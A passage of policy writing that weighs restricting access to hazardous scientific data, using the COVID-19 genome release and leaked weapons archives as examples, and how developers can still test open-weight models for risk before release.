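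Restricting data could harm science most in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic critique, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the virus on January 10, 2020, and that Moderna and BioNTech were designing vaccines with early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research that followed might have fallen into the restricted levels. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide whether to lift them before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic exemption might avoid the delay, but it could also release some data that later turn out to be dangerous.

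Access controls also make risk estimates less accurate. When a document leaves the public web, a developer's web-search test no longer covers it, but people who already downloaded it still have copies, as with the Iraqi files. Fewer people can get the document afterwards, as intended, but the gap between the developer's estimate and the true worst case grows for those who already have it.

Bloomfield and colleagues limit their proposal to new data largely because access controls work best before data become widely available. Access controls can't recover the Khan network's designs or the copies of Iran's archive. For documents like these, a developer can still test the model with surrogates, allow a margin, and give a laboratory with restricted files time to test the model before the weights are public. The release decision affects only the new model, because anyone who holds the documents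 can keep using every open-weight model released before it.
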